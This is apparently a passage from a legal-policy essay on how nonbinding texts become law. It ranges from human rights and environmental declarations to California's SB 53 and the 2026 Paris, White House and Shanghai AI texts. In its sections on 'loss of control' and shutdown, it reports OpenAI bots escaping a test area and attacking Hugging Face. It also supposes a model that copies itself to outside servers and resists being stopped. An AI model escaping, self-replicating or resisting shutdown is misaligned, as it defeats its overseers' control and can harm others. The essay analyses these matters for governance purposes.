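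The AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and presumes that any model above it has systemic risk. Providers can contest that presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider thresholds used in federal law and international standards, and whether companies can tell beforehand that a rule will cover them.

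### What is in force in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) still treats basic questions of implementation as open, including which companies the Act should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Public summaries of incidents are due from 2027. Only the attorney general can sue, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face one.

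New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Ziosi traces both laws to California's example. In a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom presented California's law as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal law.

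The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, it must consider the commitments a company made under the code. Schwab and colleagues report that Anton Leicht, a critic of this approach, thinks repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile.

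In early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator announced a stricter bill intended to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The Trump administration then tried other ways to prevent state regulation.

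An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, a law firm's analysis, explains that an executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, so the government must rely on the Constitution or existing statutes. Manatt expects SB 53 to be a target under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

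The task force's first case concerned Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Since Colorado did not fight to keep enforcing the law, the outcome is weak evidence of how a contested case against SB 53 would end.

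Congress has also returned to the subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that nobody had published a text and that the government's exact powers were still under discussion. Such a bill, if passed, could end the state laws and restore the power to stop a release, which New York's legislators had given up.

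Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting rules at least as strict as the state's own. A company can then choose to follow the federal text instead, and failing to follow it violates California law. Guidance documents are usually nonbinding, so California could make a federal recommendation enforceable against companies that choose to follow it.

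### Why legislators used the industry's terms

Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, links to the Seoul text and states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". According to the Act's findings, the major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but not all of them report consistently enough. New York's amended law repeats this almost word for word. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 on similar grounds, as a way to formalize what it and other companies already did.

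These statements support the view that companies shaped the law by writing first. The name of the required document also became closer to the companies' wording. In July 2025 Wiener's office still called it a "safety and security protocol", the term used in the vetoed SB 1047 and in New York's first bill. By September it was called a "frontier AI framework".

Legislators may also simply have used the only terms anyone had tried out. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a group of experts, whose report recommended an approach called "trust, but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. Ziosi defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the technical expertise and that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action,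 Encode and Secure AI Project, which are advocacy groups, not AI companies.

Legislators had other terms to choose from in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, which they had written, debated and passed. The company frameworks were also largely untested, since they were about two years old and no court or regulator had ever decided whether a company was complying with one.

The companies wrote their commitments first, but that does not fully explain the state laws. At Seoul the companies publicly promised not to deploy models whose risks they could not control, and neither state enacted that promise. The states also set figures for deaths and damage far below those in the companies' policies, and their computing threshold came from a president rather than the companies.

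Lobbying and the governors' veto power explain more of what the California and New York laws contain. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* (Andrews) cites industry pressure as one cause of the changes in New York. In both states, the legislature first passed a bill that would have restricted the release of dangerous models, and the governor refused to accept it. The duties that survived were mostly ones that companies had already taken on voluntarily and could not easily call unworkable.

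In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. But SB 53 accepts only federal substitutes, and only for its incident-reporting rules, so a company that follows the EU code must still publish its framework in California.

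## What the cases share and where they differ

Some of the phrases traced so far gained legal force within weeks, others took decades, and a few never did. The second column of the table gives the year a treaty or statute took effect or a court relied on the text.

| Nonbinding text | Legal effect | Outcome | Change in wording | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948 | 1953 (Europe), 1976 (worldwide) | Carry-over and custom, but the Covenants omit property and asylum | Covenant added safeguards on arrest | Members split over compensation for property |
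| Stockholm Principle 21, 1972 | 1993 (treaty), 1996 (Court) | Carry-over, custom | Court replaced "do not cause damage to" with "respect" | Brazil and nine African countries wanted changes |
| Draft duty to inform, deleted in 1972 | By 2012, in Handl's view | Omission, then custom | Words about what a state "believes" disappeared | Brazil |
| Right to a healthy environment, rejected in 1972 | 1986 (Africa) | Omission, then regional treaties | Different adjectives each time | Switzerland, and five developing countries that rewrote it |
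| Precaution, Bergen 1990 and Rio 1992 | 1994 (climate convention) | Carry-over, incorporation by reference | Rio added "cost-effective" and "according to their capabilities" | States that deny it is a legal principle |
| Differentiated responsibilities, Rio 1992 | 1994 (climate convention) | Carry-over, interpretive use | "in light of different national circumstances" added in 2014 | United States |
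| Nuclear accident guidelines, 1985 | 1986 | Carry-over | More facilities and more countries to notify | Nobody blocked it |
| Pesticide code, 1985, and consent procedure, 1989 | 2004 | Carry-over, mostly of substance | "should" became "shall", and listing now needs consensus | Exporting countries |
| Codex food standards, from 1963 | 1995 | Incorporation by reference | None | EU, over hormones and sardines |
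| Seeds Undertaking, 1983 | 1993 (biodiversity convention) | Reversal | "without restriction" gave way to "sovereign rights" | Eight industrial countries and some rich in plants |
| Forest Principles, 1992 | Never | Omission | No treaty text | Malaysia, India and others |
| Declaration on Indigenous peoples, 2007 | 2007 (court), 2019 (British Columbia) | Interpretive use, incorporation by reference | Court required consent itself for large projects | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United States |
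| OECD definition of AI, 2019 and 2023 | 2021 (United States), 2024 (EU) | Carry-over | EU kept an older phrase on autonomy | EU institutions that first preferred a list of techniques |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 2026 (California) | Partial carry-over, promise not to deploy omitted | "publish" became "comply with" | Technology companies and two governors |

### Precision, agreement, institutions and crises

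Precise wording should be easier for drafters to copy and judges to apply, but in these cases some vague phrases became law and some precise ones did not. The Codex limits on drug residues and the list of information in the nuclear guidelines were precise and did become law. "Significance" and "common but differentiated responsibilities" entered treaties without a definition, while two of the clearest rules in the table, the one on seeds and the companies' promise not to deploy dangerous models, failed. Precision seems to matter more once a case reaches court. American judges enforced the ban on torture in 1980 but found the rule against "arbitrary" detention too general in 2004. Drafters can also lose a phrase by trying to make it precise, as the Commission on Human Rights did when it agreed on a right to own property and then argued over compensation.

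Broad agreement alone predicts little. No state voted against the Universal Declaration, and most of the world's states were at the conference that accepted the Forest Principles, yet only the Declaration led to worldwide treaties. Codex adopted its hormone standards by a margin of four votes, and exporters still used them against the EU. It is more useful to ask whether the states a rule would burden had agreed to it. Several had not when FAO adopted the rule on seeds. But opposition can fade. Canada voted against the declaration on Indigenous peoples in 2007, and its Parliament passed a law to implement it in 2021.

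Most of the texts that became law had an institution that kept working on them. The OECD revised its definition, UNEP and FAO ran the consent procedure for years, and Codex has kept producing standards. Principle 21 had no such institution, but governments reaffirmed it at Rio and judges quoted it. But institutions do not always preserve the original wording. FAO worked on the seeds Undertaking for almost two decades, and each round of interpretation moved it further from its opening principle.

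Crises mainly affect timing. Chernobyl led to a treaty within months, but Bhopal did not lead to a consent rule for pesticides, and most of the other texts became law without any one disaster prompting them. The spread of generative AI had a similar but milder effect when it sped up the OECD's revision of its definition.

None of the four explanations fits every case. The explanation based on an active institution has the fewest exceptions, but governments are also more likely to keep an institution working on a text they already want. The cases best fit a combination in which an institution keeps the text in use and the states that the rule would burden either accept it or cannot block it.

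### Why governments use nonbinding texts

Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) treats hardness as a matter of degree. A rule is hard if it is binding, it is precise, and a third party such as a court can interpret it. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. By this measure, the climate convention's clause on precaution is softer than its place in a treaty suggests, because its verb is "should". A Codex limit was precise from the start and became harder when WTO judges gained the power to apply the trade agreement that refers to it.

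Abbott and Snidal think governments choose softer forms when a harder one would be too burdensome, for example because many states are involved or the facts are uncertain. Soft law may be a "way station" to harder law, but they argue that it is often "preferable on its own terms". The Universal Declaration was meant as a way station, since the General Assembly asked for a covenant the same day it adopted the declaration. The United Nations forest instrument looks like a settled choice of soft law.

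Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, suggest that nonbinding texts let states test commitments before formalising them, and give the Universal Declaration as an example. The chemical consent procedure is a better example because the Declaration contained no procedure to test.

Both accounts assume that soft and hard law work together or serve as alternatives. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, argue that states also use one to undermine the other. They expect this where powerful states disagree over who gains from a rule and where several institutions cover the same subject, so that each side can take its case to the institution it prefers.

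The main example is genetically modified food. The United States favoured the WTO's food safety agreement, and the EU promoted the Cartagena Protocol. After failing to stop the Protocol, the United States demanded a clause to preserve its WTO rights, because a later treaty can prevail over an earlier one. It obtained only preamble statements that are in tension with one another.

Shaffer and Pollack found that such conflicts lead delegates to a voluntary body to bargain as if they were writing a treaty, and make judges who apply binding rules more cautious. The close votes at Codex match the first effect. The WTO judges' refusal in 1998 to decide whether precaution was customary law is consistent with the second effect, although they may simply have seen no need to decide.

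The seeds case fits this theory better than it fits the idea of a way station. Shaffer and Pollack list ways for opponents of a rule to counter it, including using new soft law or new hard law against existing soft law. The 1989 and 1991 interpretations were new soft law of this kind, and the biodiversity treaty had the effect of new hard law against existing soft law, whatever its negotiators intended.

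In a later article, Shaffer and Pollack (2011) argue that supporters of humanitarian intervention used nonbinding statements on the "responsibility to protect" to undermine the established legal limits on the use of force. The responsibility to protect is the idea that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. No text in the table weakened a binding rule in this way. The Undertaking came closest because it covered commercial varieties protected by plant breeders' rights, but those rights prevailed.

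Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, offer four reasons for choosing nonbinding rules:

- Everyone may gain from using the same rule, so nobody needs to enforce it. A shared definition of AI is a good example, because a company selling in many countries benefits when their laws use the same terms.
- Breaking a binding rule can hurt both sides, since retaliation is costly and a lost reputation benefits nobody. If violations are likely, a softer rule may do less damage. This could explain the Forest Principles, though the negotiating texts do not show that governments reasoned this way.
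- A leading state can depart from a nonbinding rule at low cost, and others may follow, which changes the rule without formal renegotiation. The joint statement in which the United States and China altered the formula on differentiated responsibilities worked in a similar way, although the original formula was in a treaty.
- Courts and international organisations can interpret binding rules in decisions that bind few or no states but change what all states expect. The International Court of Justice did this in its 2025 opinion on climate change, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber did it in 2011.

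Guzman and Meyer call the last of these "international common law". It matters most for wording, because a court can extend a phrase to states that would never have agreed to that in a negotiation. Their other reasons explain why governments prefer a nonbinding form, but not which phrases later survive.

Some lawyers reject the whole category of soft law. Prosper Weil, a French international lawyer, wrote in 1983 that such obligations are "simply not law at all", and warned that blurring the line between law and non-law could destabilise the legal system. Jan Klabbers, another international lawyer, argued in 1996 that a rule cannot be more or less binding. Two years later he added that soft law can hide the exercise of power at citizens' expense. The British memorandum on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda illustrates his concern, since the people it affected had no enforceable rights under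 it.

The sceptics are right about the legal status of every text in the table, but legal status alone does not explain why lawmakers reused one phrase and discarded another, or why Brazil fought so hard over a principle that would not have been binding.

### How much treaties copy from one another

A trade agreement that Canada and Peru signed in 2008 contains a "Schedule of Colombia" in its government procurement annexes. Canada was also negotiating an agreement with Colombia, which it signed a week later. *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig 2015) introduces a large study of copying with this apparent slip.

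One study compared each of 211 English-language bilateral trade agreements, signed from 1954 to 2009, with those already in existence, including some from the same year. This made 22,351 comparisons, in which software counted any shared run of five or more words as a match. The median agreement shared 69 per cent of its text with its closest match, and the average was 58 per cent. Requiring whole sentences to match lowered the overlap by only about ten percentage points, so the result does not depend on short common phrases. The abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), reports that at least a hundred agreements took 80 per cent or more of their contents from a single treaty.

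Allee and Elsig's comparison left out most annexes, the longest agreements and texts in other languages, and their software gives a routine definition the same weight as a disputed clause. In nearly all of the closest matches, one country or group of countries was a party to both agreements, so much of the overlap they measured was governments reusing their own text. That is strong evidence of a drafting habit but weaker evidence that one government influenced another.

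Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, tried to explain the habit by studying clauses on labour and the environment in 348 trade agreements from 1989 to 2009. They counted how often each five-word sequence appeared in two clauses and calculated a similarity score:

similarity = Σ(AᵢBᵢ) ÷ (√ΣAᵢ² × √ΣBᵢ²)

Here Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the number of times sequence i appears in each clause. The score is 0 if the clauses share no sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Two nearly identical sentences on labour rights, one from the American agreement with Jordan and the other from the American agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic, score 0.65. They differ in a few words, such as "domestic law" in one and "its law" in the other, but each changed word breaks several sequences.

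Peacock and colleagues treated a score of at least 0.5 as shared boilerplate, standard wording that drafters reuse. Each set of labour clauses shared boilerplate with 3.5 others on average, and each set of environmental clauses with 0.4. They found that popular clauses attracted further copying, which fits the idea that drafters reuse text to save time and avoid uncertainty. They did not find that powerful states systematically imposed their wording. Allee and Elsig, by contrast, write in the abstract of their published version that the main copiers include powerful states that want to spread their rules. Both findings can be true, since governments may push harder for their own text on tariffs or investment than on labour standards.

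All these figures measure copying from one treaty to another, so they do not show how much treaties take from declarations. They do make it less surprising that wording carries over from declarations to treaties. If negotiators routinely reuse available text, they are more likely to adopt a usable sentence from a declaration than an idea that nobody has yet put into words.

### Vague nouns and repeated promises in AI texts

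*Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations* (Qiu and Cheng, 2026) examines 47 international documents on AI, most of them nonbinding. It compares their word frequencies with those in general American English and then analyzes the important terms in context. "Security" appears in 38 of the documents and "safety" in 36.

Qiu and Cheng found that the nouns "protection" and "prevention" occur far more often than the verbs "protect" and "prevent". A phrase such as "the protection of personal data" does not say who must protect the data or from whom. They argue that such nouns help governments and companies agree on the surface but leave the commitment too ambiguous to enforce. Requirements for human oversight have a similar weakness, because documents often let the organisation using the system decide how much oversight is enough.

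The word counts are solid, but the conclusion about enforcement is an interpretation. Qiu and Cheng did not trace how courts or regulators applied any phrase, and they left out the AI Act because it was too long for their comparison. The older cases also include a counterexample, "No one shall be subjected to torture," which does not name who must refrain from torture but became one of the firmest rules in international law. The missing subject did little harm because states knew what conduct the rule forbade, whereas "protection" leaves both the actor and the conduct open.

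The 47 documents also represent fewer than 47 independent opinions. Thirty-three of them mention human rights law, which traces back largely to the Universal Declaration. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) notes that the G20's AI recommendation follows the OECD principles. Eight of the thirteen documents in that paper's collection came from EU bodies.

Repetition may also weaken a text. Floridi's *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* compares declarations to money that a central bank prints without a matching rise in output. Each unenforced declaration on AI makes the next one less likely to influence anyone, because governments and companies learn that nothing will follow. Officials can also point to the declarations when campaigners ask for laws.

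Floridi separates nonbinding texts that prepare for binding rules from those that replace them. He suggests checking a draft for four features: an expiry or review date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable actors, and monitoring or reporting. A text with none of them is almost certainly a substitute for law. By this test, he classifies the UNESCO recommendation on AI and the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits as substitutes, and the OECD principles as a partial exception.

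Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration had none of the four features and still became customary law, so the test would have failed on it. Floridi could reply that the principle was new in 1972, while the summit declarations repeat one another. His evidence that repetition does damage comes mainly from research on people who ignore repeated warnings and from technology companies' codes of conduct between 2004 and 2019. Those codes had little effect, and the EU then passed binding laws. But the long run of unkept promises may have strengthened the case for legislation, so this history can also support the opposite conclusion.

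The Seoul summit is also a difficult case for Floridi's classification. He counts the governments' statement as a substitute for law, but the commitments that companies made at the same summit named the companies and set a deadline, and California's legislators built on them sixteen months later. No international treaty followed, however, and Floridi mainly has treaties in mind. He says his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely, but nobody has yet measured this across a large number of declarations.

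### Would governments have chosen the same words anyway?

Matching wording in a declaration and a later treaty does not prove that the declaration influenced the treaty. The same governments often write both, with the same interests and sometimes the same diplomats, and might have chosen the same words without the earlier text. This is the best explanation for some cases. The climate convention and the Rio Declaration came out of overlapping negotiations in 1992, so neither need be the source of the other's wording on differentiated responsibilities. The duty not to harm other states is older than the Stockholm Declaration, so later treaties could have included it without that declaration.

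Copied oddities are the best evidence that a law took its wording from an earlier text, because two groups of drafters are unlikely to produce the same oddity independently. The nuclear guidelines and convention share an unneeded comma, and the AI Act kept a phrase on autonomy that the OECD had replaced. These details do not show that the rules themselves depended on the earlier texts. After Chernobyl, governments would almost certainly have written a convention on reporting accidents even if the IAEA had published nothing.

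Drafting records can confirm which source the drafters used, as the United Nations annotations do for the Covenants' statement on human dignity. But they don't show what the drafters would have written without that source.

Deleted phrases provide another test of whether governments' interests alone determine the law, and the results are mixed. If so, removing a phrase from a declaration should make little difference. The duty to inform other states supports the sceptic, because it became a rule even though governments had deleted it in 1972. The right to property is evidence against the sceptic. It was left out of the Covenants when a compromise failed by one vote, so the wording and the voting procedure mattered as much as what governments wanted.

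The sceptic's argument is weakest where other people used a text and it had effects its authors had not negotiated. The words "according to their capabilities" lowered the standard of precaution that developing countries might owe on the seabed, and an old Codex list helped Peru win the sardines case. Common interests do not explain these results, since the EU did not want to lose and the Chamber otherwise rejected lighter duties for poorer sponsoring states. In both cases, a binding text referred to the nonbinding one.

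Where lawmakers copied phrases, the earlier text often supplied the wording of a rule and sometimes its limits, but it is much harder to show that the rule itself came from that text. A better test would compare two similar subjects that governments took up at the same time, when only one had a nonbinding text ready. The IAEA's special session of 1986 comes close, because governments adopted two conventions there under the same political pressure, but the agency had already published guidelines on both subjects.

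## The AI safety texts of 2026, read as future law

In the older cases, wording usually became law when an institution kept using a text and the states that a rule would burden accepted it or could not block it. In the second half of 2026, governments and companies signed three texts on AI that later lawmakers may draw on. Two are nonbinding: the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, and an accord between President Trump and six companies. The third is a treaty creating a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

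### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for everyone involved according to their role, and systems for sharing information and early warnings.

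Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text is too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk and did not repeat the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back models whose risks exceeded the companies’ own thresholds.

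The text of the Paris call changed within hours of its release. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add "verification" to these urgent measures. The Dutch version also names three more governments but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that the Canadian version includes.

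In arms control, verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promises, often by inspection, so a treaty drafter could base a good deal on that word. The Paris text has several published versions under two titles, so a lawyer who cites it will have to specify which one. A treaty, by contrast, has an agreed official text and usually a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps it.

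### The White House accord

Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, Trump had signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. (Some reports list Elon Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.) Microsoft did not sign. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Its title refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Other people use the term for AI that far exceeds human ability, so a judge reading the accord in ten years could easily misread its scope.

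The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording.

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and keep it from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
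2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because it enforces a framework the company writes itself.

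Trump called the accord "morally binding". FAO's legal counsel said nearly the same about the seeds Undertaking in 1983, and the Undertaking's central principle did not survive. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but that its signatories accept it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. That acceptance is much weaker than the General Assembly's request for a covenant on the day it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

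Debate over such a law has begun. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing laws would punish negligent companies, and safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. California had already passed a law on audit standards in September.

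The accord at first had no dates. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and agreed deadlines with the six companies on 3 December. Each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, though there are no penalties for missing the date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The companies also accepted January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

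### The Shanghai agreement

On 16 July, 29 states signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. It does not list the United States or any EU member.

Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports two general commitments, to a "people-centered approach" and to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". A treaty that creates an organisation usually binds its members mainly on matters such as voting, money and membership, so this agreement's effect on AI rules will depend on what the organisation adopts later, as with Codex.

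China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a nonbinding proposal from October 2023, also called for a people-centred approach. The phrase reached a treaty in less than three years, but this is weak evidence that the Initiative influenced other governments, because China proposed both texts and its diplomats use the phrase widely. The plan for an institution changed more. In 2023 China supported discussing one within the United Nations framework, but the new organisation is independent and has its headquarters in Shanghai.

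According to Xinhua, the organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) has "equitable" instead of "fair", probably as a translation of the same Chinese word. The difference could matter because developing countries have argued for decades that equity requires richer states to do more, and a member seeking computing power or training from richer members would prefer "equitable". WTO judges in the sardines dispute used the French text of a standard to settle what the English meant.

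| | Paris Declaration | White House accord | Shanghai agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 9 November 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| By | Nine governments and nine companies | President Trump and six companies | 29 states |
| Notable absences | United States, China, Google, Meta | Microsoft | United States, EU members |
| Status | Nonbinding | Nonbinding | Treaty |
| Who could keep the text in use | No body of its own | White House task force | The organisation |

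Neither the United States nor China, home to most frontier developers, signed the Paris Declaration. This is a little like the seeds Undertaking, which lacked the support of countries whose companies owned much of the improved seed. But three of the leading American AI companies signed the Declaration, whereas no seed company joined the Undertaking. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), which would give the Declaration another chance of reaching governments that stayed out.

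The Paris text is also worded in more detail than the other two, and five of its phrases show the choices it leaves to lawmakers.

### "Loss of control"

The common framework is supposed to focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The signatories do not say who must lose control, over what, or for how long.

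The News International reports that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI bots escaped from a testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies signed the Declaration four months later. On a broad reading of the phrase, OpenAI lost control when the bots left the testing area, while on a narrow reading it kept control for as long as its staff could switch them off.

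Lawmakers have already begun to choose between these readings. The EU code of practice describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to the narrow reading. SB 53 covers a model that "evades the control of its developer or user", but only where there is also a risk of mass casualties or very large damage.

Without such a definition, a court might find "loss of control" too indefinite to decide a case, as the US Supreme Court did with the norm against "arbitrary" detention in 2004. A model that copied itself to outside servers and resisted every attempt to stop it would count as loss of control on any reading. The OpenAI bots are a harder case, and lawyers are more likely to argue over incidents like that.

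The phrase also appears only in a list of subjects to focus on, so a legislator who wanted a rule would have to write both the duty and the definition.

### Shutting down what is "within their control"

Developers promise to have "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down a model's operations "within their control", including training and models that a company uses only internally. Legislators could copy this Paris promise most easily, because it describes something an inspector can check and most developers can already do. The promise does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism. It also gives restrictions and pauses as examples of a shutdown, so a company could claim to have complied by limiting how many requests a model accepts.

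In Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, the word "control" extended a state's duty to its ships on the high seas. In the Paris text, "within their control" instead narrows the scope. Mistral AI, Cohere and Black Forest Labs have released the weights of some of their models, and a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running. Those companies could hardly have signed without the limit, which is probably one reason for it.

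Read literally, the promise stops applying when people most need it, because a model that has escaped to a stranger's server is no longer within its developer's control. A court could avoid this result by holding that the developer must build the mechanism while it still has control, and the reference to training supports that reading. A legislator could settle the point by covering any operation that the developer "controls or could reasonably have kept under its control".

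If a strict duty ends when a developer gives up control, the developer also has a reason to release its model's weights early. The seabed judges had a similar worry in 2011, when they refused to let mining companies escape strict rules by choosing a lenient sponsoring state. The Paris signatories address open models separately, but they only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove a model's safeguards.

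### Standards "recognized by competent national authorities"

The Declaration's firmest promise is to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Like the WTO's food safety agreement, it refers to standards without repeating them. It seems to include standards that authorities have not yet adopted, so a company that signed in 2026 may have promised to follow standards that do not exist yet.

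The WTO agreement names Codex as the source of food standards. The Paris text names no authority, and its use of the word "national" causes a problem. Neither the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU, nor California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, is a national authority. Read literally, the text leaves out the regulators in the two places with the best-known binding rules on frontier developers. A sensible court would read it more broadly, since the signatories included EU members and Californian companies. The wording "competent public authorities" would have avoided the problem.

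"Recognized" lets an authority approve a standard written by someone else, whether a private standards body or the industry. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If a federal agency recognized the result, the promise of strict compliance that OpenAI and Anthropic made in Paris would cover standards they had helped to write, since both companies signed both texts. The phrase does not limit the authorities to those of signatory states, so a US agency would count even though the United States stayed out.

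Governments may also disagree about whose recognition counts. A company that sells one model in nine countries could face nine standards, and the Declaration has no rule for choosing between them. In the tuna dispute, the WTO's judges faced a similar problem and asked whether the organisation behind a label was open to every WTO member. A national authority could not pass that test, so its standards would carry little weight as international ones unless other governments adopted them.

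### Evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"

Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The qualifiers apply to the evaluation and probably not to the disclosure, because they come after the "and" that joins the two promises.

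"Proportionate to the risk" is the more useful of the two conditions. It implies that a more dangerous model needs more outside testing, and European judges are used to asking whether a measure is proportionate. "Appropriate" does not give a court a standard to apply, and the signatories used it twice in one sentence without saying who decides what is appropriate. The reference to existing practices may be the most damaging, because a developer that has never let outsiders test its models before release could argue that this is its existing practice.

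A lawmaker who copied the sentence could leave these words out, as the Cartagena Protocol left out "cost-effective" when it turned Rio's principle on precaution (Principle 15) into rules on imports. A law that incorporated the sentence by reference would include them. The seabed regulations cited Principle 15 and so included its phrase "according to their capabilities", which the judges then had to give an effect.

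The White House accord is firmer on this point. Its companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", without the qualifier "where appropriate". A legislator who wanted strong wording on outside checks could find it there, even though the president who signed the accord opposes robust regulation. But the auditors in the accord examine a company's controls, while the evaluators in the Paris text examine its models, so a law that copied either text would provide only one of these checks.

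### "AI control incidents"

The last phrase comes from a sentence in which the signatories "recognize the value of" better arrangements for sharing "timely information" about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals", meaning early signs that serious harm may follow. The signatories do not define an AI control incident. It could mean an event in which people lose control of a model, or a failure of what some researchers call AI control, safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Under the second meaning, a crash in a monitoring program would be an incident even if the model behaved perfectly.

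Like "significance" in the nuclear convention of 1986, "serious" has no fixed threshold. The company that runs the model would decide what counts as serious, at least until a regulator disagreed.

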